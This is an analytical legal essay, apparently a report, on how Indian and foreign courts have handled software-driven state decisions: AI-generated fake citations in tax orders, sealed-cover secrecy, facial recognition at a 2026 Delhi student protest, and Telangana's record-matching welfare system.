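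LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* (2025) describes the three judgments as AI-generated. The judges assumed so too, but nobody proved it. The department called the citations an error without explaining where they came from. The judges wrote that the officer had to show his source. They cancelled the assessment and ordered a fresh notice, a hearing in person, a reasoned order, and at least seven days' notice of any judgment the officer meant to cite.

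Other courts have since done much the same:

- The Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed a tax notice that still contained an AI tool's drafting suggestions, ThePrint reported, including an offer to "make it lethal". It allowed a new order if officials examined the facts independently.
- The Gujarat High Court quashed the cancellation of a business's tax registration in August 2026, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The safeguards listed by Taxo.online include checking that judgments are authentic and still good law, and having the officer think independently.
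- The Supreme Court considered a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown. Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, wrote that the bench had checked the citations individually. Some cases did not exist or had fake citations, and some real ones did not support the officer's point. The Court set the penalty aside (LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026)).

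The Delhi High Court held that courts should rarely interfere at the notice stage, even though the taxpayer alleged that the notice cited invented judgments (Studycafe's *Delhi HC Reprimands State GST Department for using AI-Generated Fake Case Laws*). This is reasonable because the taxpayer can point out the fakes in his reply. But a person whose payments stop on the day the notice arrives needs the court to step in sooner.

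These cases were easy for a judge, who can look up a citation in minutes. Even so, the Gujarat High Court dismissed the appeal in the diamond case before the Supreme Court checked the citations. A judge cannot check a risk score unless the department discloses how it produced the score and how often such scores are wrong.

### Secret evidence and the MediaOne ruling

In January 2022 the central government refused to renew the broadcasting permission of MediaOne, a news channel in Kerala, because the Home Ministry had denied it security clearance. The channel never learned why. The ministry gave its files to the Kerala High Court in a sealed cover, an envelope that only the judges open, and the High Court upheld the refusal based on material that the channel could not answer.

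The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 5 April 2023. Chandrachud and Justice Hima Kohli observed that courts had so far used the proportionality test only for rights such as privacy and speech, and had judged limits on fair procedure by a vague standard of reasonableness. They applied the four conditions from *Modern Dental College* to procedure as well. The person affected must first show that officials infringed the core of a fair hearing, but need not show that a fair hearing would have changed the result. The state must then justify the infringement. The Wire stressed that the test applies to the right to a hearing and to reasons generally, as well as to the use of sealed covers.

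The judges adapted the test for secret documents. Whoever opposes disclosure must show that releasing the information would injure the public interest, that no less restrictive means would prevent the injury equally well, and that the interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. The judges rejected the ministry's claim that all reports by investigative agencies are secret, because it covered a whole class of documents.

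If secrecy is justified, the court can order a redacted copy or a summary. It can also appoint a lawyer to see the material and argue for the excluded party. Neither side may then rely on the document itself. By contrast, a sealed cover lets the state rely on evidence that its opponent cannot answer. The judges quoted Lord Kerr of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, who warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

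When the judges examined the file on MediaOne, they found that the Intelligence Bureau had objected to the channel's criticism of government policy, although the Constitution protects such criticism. The Bureau had also alleged that shareholders sympathised with an Islamic organisation, but the organisation was not banned, and the file contained no evidence connecting the shareholders to it.

It is uncertain how far other benches will follow this reasoning. The *Amit Iron* judges quoted the MediaOne ruling on disclosure. But when the borrowers argued that a minimal oral hearing was the less restrictive alternative, the judges took one paragraph to call the existing procedure proportionate, without comparing the two.

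### Source code, thresholds and error rates

None of these rulings concerned software, but the MediaOne test can be applied to it. Suppose the pension department refuses to disclose anything about its model because pensioners would learn to cheat it. The department would have to justify withholding each item separately. Its argument is plausible for the exact weight the model gives to electricity use, since a household could split its supply between two meters. The argument fails for the error rate, because knowing that 40 per cent of the flagged pensioners were eligible would not help anyone hide income. Knowing the cut-off score of 80 would be little help to someone who did not know his own score.

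For the items that do carry a risk, the judge would look for a less restrictive option than total secrecy. The department could give the widow a summary of how the model works and show her all the data it holds on her. A court-appointed lawyer, helped by an independent engineer, could examine the rest.

A vendor's trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusal, because the *MediaOne* test protects the public interest and a company's interest in its product is private. The department might instead rely on the *Amit Iron* exception for third parties, but the judges, in their conclusions, confined that exception to privacy and required banks to release the rest of the document. The department could also have negotiated a right to disclose test results when it bought the model. The widow needs her own record, the rule or score applied to it, and evidence of how often that rule or score is wrong.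 She rarely needs the source code, which the vendor has a legitimate interest in keeping from its competitors.

If the department still refuses, a judge following MediaOne could exclude the score from the case. The department would then have to defend its decision with other evidence, such as a report of a home visit. If it had none, the court would set the decision aside. That gives the department a reason to limit its claims of secrecy.

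Mishra and Yadav (2026), in *The Right to Algorithmic Explanation as a Facet of Article 21*, argue that courts should derive an explicit right to explanation from the right to life, as they derived the rights to legal aid and livelihood. The right would apply when a decision has serious consequences for life or livelihood, the process is opaque, and the person has no other effective way to contest it. The last condition could harm claimants, because a department with a complaints office would argue that they can already contest decisions and so need no explanation. But a complaint is of little use to someone who does not know what went wrong. Natural justice law already entitles claimants to notice and reasons, whatever complaints procedure exists.

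### The Dutch SyRI judgment

In the Netherlands, the District Court of The Hague held on 5 February 2020 that the legislation behind a secret welfare-fraud model, the System Risk Indication (SyRI), breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had brought the case. SyRI pooled different agencies' data on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to select whom to investigate. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

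The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had refused to reveal the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not verify the state's account of how the system worked or check whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The law also did not require officials to tell people they had been flagged. The court found the legislation too opaque and too hard to check to strike a fair balance. The state argued that a flag only led to an investigation, but the judges still found that it significantly affected private life. The widow does not need so broad a finding, since her department stopped the money without investigating.

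SyRI was a privacy case, and an Indian judge may treat it as persuasive but is not bound by it. The main difference from the Aadhaar ruling is that the Dutch court counted missing information against the state, whereas the Aadhaar majority relied on a presentation by the official who ran the system.

The Dutch government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. But the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", took effect in March 2025 and lets certain groups of public bodies combine their records to fight fraud and organised crime.

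European law has moved towards requiring explanations of automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a credit-scoring case that a person subject to an automated decision must receive an intelligible account of how the system used her data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. India has no equivalent of either rule, but the trade-secret procedure closely resembles the one the MediaOne judges designed for state secrets.

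### What an adequate notice would say

The Reserve Bank's 2024 directions offer a starting point. They require banks to give complete details of the transactions behind a proposed fraud label, allow at least 21 days for a reply, and then issue an order that deals with it. For record matching, a notice to Syed Ali, the rickshaw puller in Telangana, could meet that standard in a few lines:

> We propose to cancel your family's food card on 30 June because families that own a car do not qualify. The transport department's records show a car registered to Syed Hyder Ali. Our software linked it to you because the names are similar. If the car is not yours, tell the ration office by 21 June, in person or in writing. The officer there can keep your card active.

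He could answer that in one sentence. The department would need to word the notice carefully because it reveals another man's property, but it could leave out the car's number and the owner's address. It should also state what matched besides the names. If nothing else did, an official would probably see how weak the match was while writing the notice.

A notice based on the widow's fraud score is much harder to write. The department could tell her that she scored 84, mainly because of her electricity use and her land, and that it stops payments above 80. All of that may be accurate, in which case she would have no false record to correct.

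Even the list of causes can be uncertain. Suppose the model gives everyone 54 points and adds 30 only for people who both own land and use a lot of electricity. The widow scores 84. She would score 54 if she had no land or used little electricity, so either fact could account for all 30 points. A common method based on the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint gain, would assign 15 points to each. Both accounts are correct, but they would lead her to contest different things. Real models can contain thousands of such combinations.

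More fundamentally, the score is not a reason for stopping a pension. The pension rules exclude people above an income limit but do not mention electricity. In *Amit Iron* the judges repeated an older description of reasons as "the links between the materials on which certain conclusions are based" and the conclusions themselves. The model's link is statistical, in that six in ten people with scores like the pensioner's turned out to be ineligible. She cannot rebut that by explaining that her late husband's oxygen machine caused the high bill, unless an official has the power to disregard the score.

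Home visits would also solve this problem, because the notice could then be based on what the official found, such as rent from a second house. The widow could dispute that finding as easily as Syed Ali could dispute the claim about the car.

### Whether hearings are workable at this scale

Departments object that they cannot give a hearing to everyone software flags. The judges in *Amit Iron* found the same objection persuasive for banks, citing Reserve Bank figures that they called alarming. But only 7,950 of the 23,953 frauds that banks reported in 2024–25 concerned loans, the kind of case before the Court. More than half were card and internet frauds.

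Banks were able to follow the written procedure that the 2023 ruling required. By March 2025 they had withdrawn 783 fraud labels, covering 1.13 trillion rupees, because they had not followed natural justice. In 2024–25 they reported 122 older cases again after re-examining them properly. The other borrowers were not necessarily innocent, since some of their cases may still have been under review. The withdrawals show that officials who skip a hearing may later have to undo the decision and start again.

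The pension department could manage the hearings, because only the 20,000 flagged pensioners out of a million need one. If each reply takes half an hour, fifty officials working eight hours a day could deal with all of them in 25 working days. With three weeks for pensioners to answer, the process would take about two months, so it would cost no more in wrong payments than the home visits would. The department could try to recover some of that money afterwards.

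Most pensioners could reply in writing or through a relative, and the department could reserve meetings for those who ask. If it can identify 20,000 people in an afternoon, it can also print a letter to each of them. The software has saved staff from screening the other 980,000 pensioners by hand, and the department can use some of that time for hearings.

The objection is stronger when officials must act on millions of people within weeks, because even short written replies would overwhelm them. A court should then ask who set the deadline. A cyclone or an epidemic may justify acting first and hearing people afterwards, as the judges allowed in Maneka Gandhi's passport case. If the department chose the deadline itself, it should hear people first, because it can flag fewer of them at a time.

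## Facial recognition by the police

Police who scan a crowd with facial recognition do not notify the people in it, whereas a pension department has time to write to the people its software flags. Most people the police scan never learn of it, so few go to court. The largest Indian case began with a student protest in Delhi in the summer of 2026. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether the police had the legal power to scan the protesters.

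### How a face becomes a police lead

1. A camera films everyone in view, and the software finds each face in the picture.
2. The software converts each face into a template, the set of numbers that it uses for comparison.
3. It compares that template with templates made from photographs in a police database.
4. It raises an alert if the closest photograph scores above the match threshold.
5. An officer compares the two pictures and should then check who the person is.
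6. The police stop, question or arrest the person, or put the match on file.

Police can run facial recognition live, so that officers at a gate can stop someone, or later on recorded footage. Either way, the software has to measure every face and search for a match, because it cannot otherwise tell a wanted man from a student with no record.

Delhi Police said in July 2022, in reply to requests under the Right to Information Act, that it treated a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a positive match. It said it generally used facial recognition only to find missing persons, investigate heinous crimes and identify dead bodies. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* traces the system's authority to an internal order of 9 June 2022, which lists similar uses but not protests.

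Each vendor picks its own scoring scale, so a score of 80 per cent may be a strict threshold in one product and a lax one in another. It does not mean an 80 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person, and only a test on known faces can show how often matches at that score are wrong. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, the Delhi digital rights group that obtained the replies, the police could still pursue a match below 80 per cent if they found other evidence to support it.

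### The cameras at Jantar Mantar

In May 2026 about 2.2 million people sat NEET, the national entrance test for medical colleges, and the authorities voided the results after the paper apparently leaked. Around the same time, Chief Justice Surya Kant compared jobless young people to cockroaches. Satirists founded the Cockroach Janta Party, whose name mocks the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, and it took up the leak as a cause (Inzamam and Kar, 2026, *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching*). Kant also leads the bench hearing the cases about the protest.

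The sit-in began around 20 June at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest ground, with police permission. On 20 July marchers set out for Parliament and clashed with the police. The police say the crowd numbered more than 30,000 and had stopped being peaceful (Jain 2026, *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*). The protesters' lawyers allege that officers used pellet guns, rubber bullets and canes studded with nails, according to the Supreme Court of India's order of 28 July in *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India* (2026). The order also records the government's claim that criminals had infiltrated the site and that more than 280 officers suffered serious injuries.

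Police identified people at the site with several devices. A van called Ikshana had eight cameras with a 360-degree view and compared the faces of passers-by with police databases. The police had introduced it before the 2023 G20 summit, according to Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?*. After the clashes, they added four facial recognition units at the main entry and exit points and linked them to their database, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Police Deploys Facial Recognition System at Jantar Mantar Protest Site* (2026). Rahim, whose petition challenges the whole operation, says officers also wore AjnaLens smart spectacles, which match faces, and he attached procurement records to show that the police had bought them.

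Rahim also alleges that officers checked protesters' fingerprints at random, without arresting anyone, using Abhigyan, a phone app that searches the national fingerprint database. He says that officers used their own phones to film people, that there were no signs warning of facial recognition, and that some officers threatened to send protesters' pictures to their parents and colleges. Inzamam and Kar, who covered the protest, saw drones, a permanent surveillance tower and photographers hired by the police.

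The matches soon became the government's main evidence of infiltration. By 24 July the police had told reporters that the system had found more than 2,500 people with criminal backgrounds, and an official quoted by The Week (2026) called it "a strong deterrent".

### The petition and the affidavit

A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), filed his petition on 28 July, the day the Supreme Court ordered the police to preserve all footage of the protests and keep protesters' personal data out of the public domain. He wants the Court to stop the police from scanning peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law that allows it. Failing that, he asks for an impact assessment before every deployment. He also wants the police to disclose the database, the match threshold and the vendors' contracts, and to let anyone who was present see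 their data and have it deleted.

On 13 August the Court agreed to hear the petition together with earlier ones about the protest, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reported that it also issued notice to the central government and the Delhi police commissioner. The News Minute's *Explained* describes a separate public interest petition in the Delhi High Court about police surveillance of the same protest.

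The police filed their answer on 17 August. Roy, in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, quotes their assurance that the system "does not automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles" of everyone present. They called it a legitimate and proportionate way to keep order, and said that their records cover people accused of serious offences, not those with traffic fines. Between 20 and 26 July it had identified 2,873 people with criminal records. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* gives the breakdown:

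| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Matched through Crime Kundli, a police biometric database | 2,402 |
| Matched through police dossiers | 471 |
| Of the total, linked to more than ten cases | 92 |
| Of the total, listed by police as "history-sheeters", or repeat offenders | 47 |

In court the next day, according to LiveLaw (2026), the Chief Justice suggested that a committee might give an opinion for the Court to examine. Lawyers for the protesters then said that no law governed the process. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta later said that a match leads to no immediate action, and that officers first verify in the field whether the person was there and then investigate.

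### Whether any law allows a crowd scan

The police need legal authority for two sets of faces, those in the database and those in the crowd. The Identification Act, which the affidavit relies on, covers the database because it lets the police keep photographs of people they have arrested. For the crowd, the government answers that the system captures only people with criminal records. That cannot be literally true, because the software has to measure every face to search for it. The government may mean that the software measures everyone for a fraction of a second and keeps only the matches. If so, the intrusion on each student is small, but it still needs a law, because the 2017 privacy ruling held that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in a public place.

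A stronger argument for the government is that the police already have the power to scan faces and need only safeguards. India's criminal procedure code lets any police officer step in to prevent a serious offence, and a duty to prevent crime arguably includes looking for known offenders. In the 1996 phone-tapping case, the Supreme Court accepted that an 1885 Act could authorise a technology it did not mention. A judge could apply the same reasoning to facial recognition.

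But the 1885 Act expressly let the government intercept private messages, so the judges were applying an existing intrusive power to new equipment. A general duty to prevent crime does not define what an officer may take from someone he does not suspect. The only written authority specific to the technology is the internal order of June 2022, which does not include protests among the permitted uses, and *Kharak Singh* held that a department's instructions to its own officers are not law.

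Both sides can cite *Malak Singh v. State of Punjab and Haryana* (1981), in which the Court let the police keep watch on habitual offenders if they did so discreetly and on reasonable grounds. Rahim reads it as requiring recorded suspicion about each person under watch. The police can reply that they were looking for such people. But the ruling allowed officers to follow a suspect and does not deal with searching thousands of other faces to find him.

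The fingerprint checks are harder to defend, because the Identification Act does not let the police take prints from people merely for attending a protest unless a magistrate orders it. If Rahim proves that officers took prints this way without an order, he should win that point even before deferential judges.

Since February 2025, European Union law has banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions: searching for certain victims and missing persons, preventing a specific terrorist threat, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a judge must approve each use in advance, as The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India* explains. Under these rules, police might be able to scan for murder suspects, but they could not scan for anyone with a criminal record.

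### How many of the matches are right

Facial recognition software can detect most wanted people and still produce mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical police scan of 10,000 people at a gate, 50 are wanted. The software detects 90 per cent of them and raises a false alert for 1 per cent of everyone else. This produces 45 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the alerts are false. If only five of the 10,000 were wanted, there would still be about 100 false alerts but only four or five true ones.

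The police can fairly point out that better software is much more accurate. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that London's Metropolitan Police uses. At one setting it spotted 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist of 10,000 and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. In the hypothetical crowd, it would produce about 45 true alerts and fewer than two false ones. The Metropolitan Police later reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in a year.

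Those results depend on the watchlist being short. When the Laboratory cut the list to 1,000 people, false alerts fell to about one in 60,000, roughly in proportion to the list's length. Biometric Update reported that Delhi's system can search a million records in 200 milliseconds. If the British software searched a list that long at the same setting, it would raise a false alert for about one passer-by in 60. A force can compensate by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. A court therefore needs to know the length of the list as well as the threshold.

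An officer quoted in Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* called the facial recognition system a "force multiplier", and police data credited it with helping to solve 16 cases in one police station's area and 13 in another. These may be real successes, but without the number of alerts, they don't show how often the software points to an innocent person. In 2018 the police told the Delhi High Court that the system they had bought to trace missing children was accurate only 2 per cent of the time. Vendors have improved their products greatly since then.

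The best evidence about Jantar Mantar comes from jail records. A newspaper investigation checked 205 of the 2,873 people, most of them accused of murder or rape, against police, court and prison records. At least 25 were in Delhi's jails on the dates when the system placed them at the protest, according to *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary on Civilsdaily, a website for civil service candidates. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported this figure. Some of the records may be wrong, but probably not all of them.

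Twenty-five out of 205 is about 12 per cent, but the true error rate among those 205 is likely to be higher, because jail records reveal a false match only when the software matches a prisoner. If false matches are equally likely for people in and out of jail, and half of those accused of such crimes are in custody, then 25 jailed matches imply about 50 false matches among the 205. If only a quarter are in custody, they imply about 100. The rate for the whole list could be different, since the investigation concentrated on the most serious charges.

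The dates are odd too. Twenty-two of the 25 have flags dated 25 or 26 July, but the police had announced more than 2,500 of the 2,873 matches by 24 July, leaving fewer than 400 for the last two days. Either the software did much worse on those days, or the dates show when officers processed the footage, not when the camera filmed it. If they are processing dates, the police may not know when a given person is supposed to have been there.

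The total also seems like a lot of serious offenders for a student protest. If the police are right that more than 30,000 people gathered on 20 July, the matches equal nearly a tenth of that day's crowd. The real proportion was lower, because the cameras scanned people for a week, including passers-by. But a court could reasonably ask the police to run the same software on an ordinary crowd, such as commuters at a metro station, and report what share it flags.

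### Whether ordinary policing would have done

The police can make a serious case that it would not. On 20 July they already had barricades, cordons and a large force, but NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* describes footage of protesters breaching the barricades and attacking officers. No officer at a gate can remember thousands of faces, and checking everyone's identity papers would delay and frighten more people than a camera does. Police traditionally respond to a violent crowd by banning the assembly, which stops everybody. A system that picks out people with records of violence and lets the students through looks milder than a ban.

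Rahim lists the alternatives as barricades, checks at the entrances, the Rapid Action Force (a riot unit) and ordinary video. The government can answer that it had most of these and they failed, but their failure does not show that face matching would have worked. Either the Ikshana van was already scanning the crowd on 20 July and did not prevent the violence, or it was not scanning and nobody has tested whether it would have. The published figures count matches, not arrests of wanted people because of an alert.

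A narrower use of the same software would give him a stronger alternative. The police could limit the watchlist to people with outstanding warrants or court orders to stay away, put up signs, delete every unmatched template at once, and require a senior officer to sign a written order with reasons and an end date. After violence, they could run face matching only on people seen on video throwing stones or breaking barricades. They already do something close to this. Brut reports that officers used footage to identify people allegedly involved in the violence before checking criminal databases.

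Under the method that the Aadhaar majority adopted from David Bilchitz, a judge would have to compare that narrower use with what the police did. The narrower use would serve most of the purpose, because a wanted man would still trigger an alert, and it would leave out a man whom a court acquitted years ago but whose photograph is still on file. He has the same right to protest as the students, and a criminal record is no ground for keeping him away.

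Two of the judges hearing Rahim's petition, the Chief Justice and Justice Bagchi, wrote the Bihar voter-roll ruling. Under that ruling, the police could argue that crowd control is their expertise and that their choice was not manifestly excessive. But the Election Commission had a statute that let it revise the rolls, and it announced the revision in advance.

The argument about the balance of gains and harms is mainly about people who have done nothing wrong. William Tharien, a 19-year-old examination candidate, told Inzamam and Kar, "I always felt watched", and said he had seen police detain students at a metro station after recognising their bags or masks from footage. The government replies that nobody faces action merely for attending. That assurance would be more convincing if the police had a rule on deleting footage, but Rahim cites a newspaper report in which a senior officer said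 that they followed no retention guidelines during the protests. The Court's preservation order now prevents deletion in any case, because the footage may prove what the police did to the protesters.

### An amnesty with 2,873 exceptions

On 1 September 2026 the Supreme Court ended the criminal cases arising from the protests of 20 to 25 July, as the government had promised the protest leaders. It used Article 142 of the Constitution, which lets it make any order needed for complete justice. But at the police's request, it made an exception that let Delhi Police register a new first information report, the document that opens a criminal case, against the 2,873 people the software had identified.

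Under the exception, the new case may cover only bodily harm and destruction of property, and those affected keep their legal remedies, according to SabrangIndia's *NEET Protests*. The Chief Justice said at the hearing, "We don't say they are offenders," according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*. The lawyer Vrinda Grover pointed out that the police had described the 2,873 only as apparently present, not as apparently involved in an offence. Another lawyer said that nobody could tell from a number who was on the list or what they had supposedly done, and the Chief Justice directed the police to file the list.

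The exception is hard to reconcile with the police's own account of the software. They had told the Court that a match is only a first step and that field verification decides, but Civilsdaily reports that verification was still pending. A person whom the software wrongly placed in the crowd may have to prove he was somewhere else, while a student whom an officer saw there no longer faces a case over those days. The 25 prisoners could prove their whereabouts with a jail register, but most people lack such good proof of where they were on a Saturday in July.

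The list is also broader than the reason given for it justifies. On 3 August the judges had said that protection could not extend to people with records of grave and heinous offences. According to Civilsdaily, however, 1,884 of the 2,873 on the list fall into a residual category of other offences. That category may include grave crimes under special laws, such as those on drugs or weapons. The affidavit does not specify whether the people on the list have been convicted, accused or merely named in a case. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports a narrower plan, in which a special team would examine only those with serious records.

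Indian law gives a suspect no hearing before the police open a case against him, so the natural justice rulings on fraud labels do not help him. The Court could still require the police to verify each match before opening a case. It could also require them to tell each person which camera and time were involved, and to give him the two pictures and the similarity score. Without this information, a person cannot show that the software mistook him for someone else.

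In the case about the murder of a police constable, Ratan Lal, during the 2020 Delhi riots, the investigating officer said that his team had identified all the accused with video enhancement tools and facial recognition software. The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* reports that 27 of the 29 accused have since received bail and that a court has discharged one. Bail is not an acquittal, and the identifications may be correct, but some of the accused spent years in jail before a trial could test them.

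### The older case in Telangana

SQ Masood, the activist who also challenged Telangana's food card cancellations, brought what was probably India's first court challenge to police facial recognition, four years before Rahim. Police in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, had stopped him during the 2021 lockdown, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. He feared that the police had put his picture into a face-matching system. When the police commissioner did not answer his legal notice, he filed a public interest petition in the Telangana High Court, which issued notice to the state on 3 January 2022.

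Masood argued, much as Rahim does now, that no law authorised the system and that the state had not shown it to be necessary or proportionate. Fortune (2022) reported nearly 700,000 cameras in and around Hyderabad, his city, up from the 5,000 that officials installed after bombings in 2013. It also reported that the police had a 20-storey command centre with software that can search the footage for known criminals.

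The case appears to be still pending, and Rahim's petition cites no Indian judgment on police facial recognition. Delhi installed 700 facial recognition cameras for Independence Day in 2024 and began a much larger expansion in 2025. The delay favours the police, because a court will find it harder to stop a system once a city's force depends on it.

The police photographed Masood individually, so he can point to an officer, a date and an act, whereas Rahim complains on behalf of thousands of people and does not say that the software flagged him. A judge who wants to avoid ruling on mass surveillance could therefore decide Masood's case on the narrow ground that an officer needs a legal power to make a man take off his mask for a photograph.

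### What two English rulings offer Indian judges

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, objected that South Wales Police had scanned him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The software did not flag him either time. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the deployments were unlawful because the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found the force's impact assessment defective.

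The judges also found that South Wales Police had breached its duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not release its training data for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force. The finding bears directly on Delhi, where the police bought their van and spectacles from private vendors. Rahim cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that false match rates differ between demographic groups, often by a factor of ten or more. An Indian judge could derive the same duty to check for bias from Article 14.

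The police won two points in *Bridges* that Indian police would cite. The judges thought that general police powers could suffice without a statute on facial recognition, if data protection law, a code of practice and published local policies set clear limits. They also accepted that the scans were proportionate. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and no weightier because the police had scanned many other people too.

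That second point depends on how the Cardiff police worked. They announced the deployments, used watchlists of a few hundred people, and their software deleted the templates of unmatched people almost at once. The reported facts from Jantar Mantar differ on the first two counts, though the police there may also discard unmatched templates. Bridges was also a privacy case. Scanning one more face may do little harm to the privacy of the others, but each person who stays away makes a protest smaller, so the numbers matter under Article 19.

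The Metropolitan Police wrote its policy with *Bridges* in mind. In 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after a false match. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy, arguing that it allowed cameras in so many places that it hardly limited the police. The High Court upheld the policy in 2026.

The London ruling supports the claim that live facial recognition can be lawful without a special Act when a published policy states the grounds for choosing a place and for putting a person on a watchlist. The Indian government will probably cite the ruling as proof that no special Act is needed, but Delhi Police has an internal order instead of a published policy, and the order does not mention protests. On the reported facts, the Delhi operation resembles the one that failed in *Bridges*, because officers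 decided for themselves whom to look for and where.

The English rulings also rest on a looser idea of law than India's. They applied the European Convention on Human Rights, under which published police policies can help satisfy the requirement that an interference be "in accordance with the law". In India, under *Kharak Singh*, such policies do not count. An Indian court that adopted the English approach would therefore weaken the legality requirement, unless it treated the policy only as a safeguard and still required a statute. In December 2025 the British government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition.

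## Welfare benefits stopped by software

Delhi Police told the Supreme Court that a face match only starts an inquiry. In Telangana, a match between two written records could be enough for officials to stop a family's subsidised rice if software linked the family to a car. The state calls this system Samagra Vedika. Posidex Technologies, a private company, first built it in 2016 to profile people of interest to the Hyderabad police, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation. The state tried it on the food scheme the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

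### How the software joins a person's records

A family in Telangana qualifies for a food card if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year in a village or 200,000 in a city, owns no business or four-wheeled vehicle, and has no member with a regular job. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and reading documents. The Samagra Vedika software now searches up to 30 government databases, covering subjects such as vehicles, land, electricity and pensions.

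These databases do not necessarily share an identity number, and a man may be "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another, so software that looked for identical spellings would miss him. Entity resolution is the technique of working out which records refer to the same person. Amnesty International described the usual procedure in its 2024 study of the system, and the last step below is the one that Telangana adds:

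1. The software cleans the records and sorts them into groups that could plausibly match, a step called blocking. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which make about 72 quadrillion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, checking every pair would take some 2,300 years.
2. Within each group, it measures how similar two records are in name, address and other details.
3. A model combines these measurements into one score. If the score passes a cutoff, the software treats the two records as the same person.
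4. It gathers all the records it has linked into a single profile.
5. It compares the profile with the eligibility rules and tags the family as ineligible if it finds, for example, a car.

Both words of Syed Ali's name also appear in "Syed Hyder Ali", so a model that counts shared words would score the pair highly. But Syed and Ali are common names in Hyderabad, so sharing them is weak evidence that two records describe the same person. Suppose the vehicle register lists a million owners, and one in a thousand has a name as close to Syed Ali's as "Syed Hyder Ali" is. A thousand owners would then match on name alone. Also matching the part of the city might leave fifty, and adding the date of birth would almost certainly rule out everyone else.

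Samagra Vedika appears to match people by name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, judging by a presentation that the state gave to the World Bank. But Amnesty found that some databases lack the date of birth or the father's name. Where a field is missing, the software can only compare the remaining fields. Neither the state nor Posidex has disclosed which details matched in Syed Ali's case.

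Once the profile wrongly links the rickshaw puller to a car, every department that consults it sees the puller listed as a car owner, and correcting the food department's own file may not remove the link.

### Why Amnesty could not test it

Amnesty spent 2023 trying to measure how often the system makes errors. Auditors would ideally have the code, the documentation and the data, but journalists who requested the code under the Right to Information Act were told only that the company had rights over it. The Act protects trade secrets unless the larger public interest justifies disclosure. Amnesty noted that the state had not considered the public interest.

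The researchers therefore tried to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product on which Posidex based Samagra Vedika. They planned to invent records, so that they would know in advance which ones belonged to the same person, and submit many variations of them to the software. The results would have shown whether it excluded eligible families arbitrarily, how well it found real duplicates, and whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. The price was too high, and a buyer might also have had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Posidex did not reply to Amnesty's letter, and the test never took place.

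Even a completed test would not have fully shown how the state's system worked, because the state may have set its own cutoff and matching rules. A reporter from The Reporters' Collective asked officials about the system but did not learn these rules. The officials agreed to demonstrate it but instead showed her a fast slide presentation, which they did not let her record or copy.

A court could get round all of these obstacles by ordering the department to run Amnesty's test itself. Invented records expose nobody's private data.

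### The order to verify 1.9 million cards

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Syed Ali's wife, Bismillah Bee, lost her card in 2016. Officials took four years to decide her application for a new one and then refused it because of the car. ASEEM, the charity where SQ Masood works, helped her trace the registration number to its real owner. The officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but refused her again, wrongly claiming that her family earned too much.

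Masood filed a public interest petition during the pandemic, when the state was giving cash relief to ration card holders. At a hearing described in The Hans India's *Telangana High Court finds fault with cancellation of ration sop*, the judges observed that officials had not followed the procedure for cancelling cards. In March 2021 the High Court nevertheless dismissed the petition because the lockdown had ended, although the cancellations had not.

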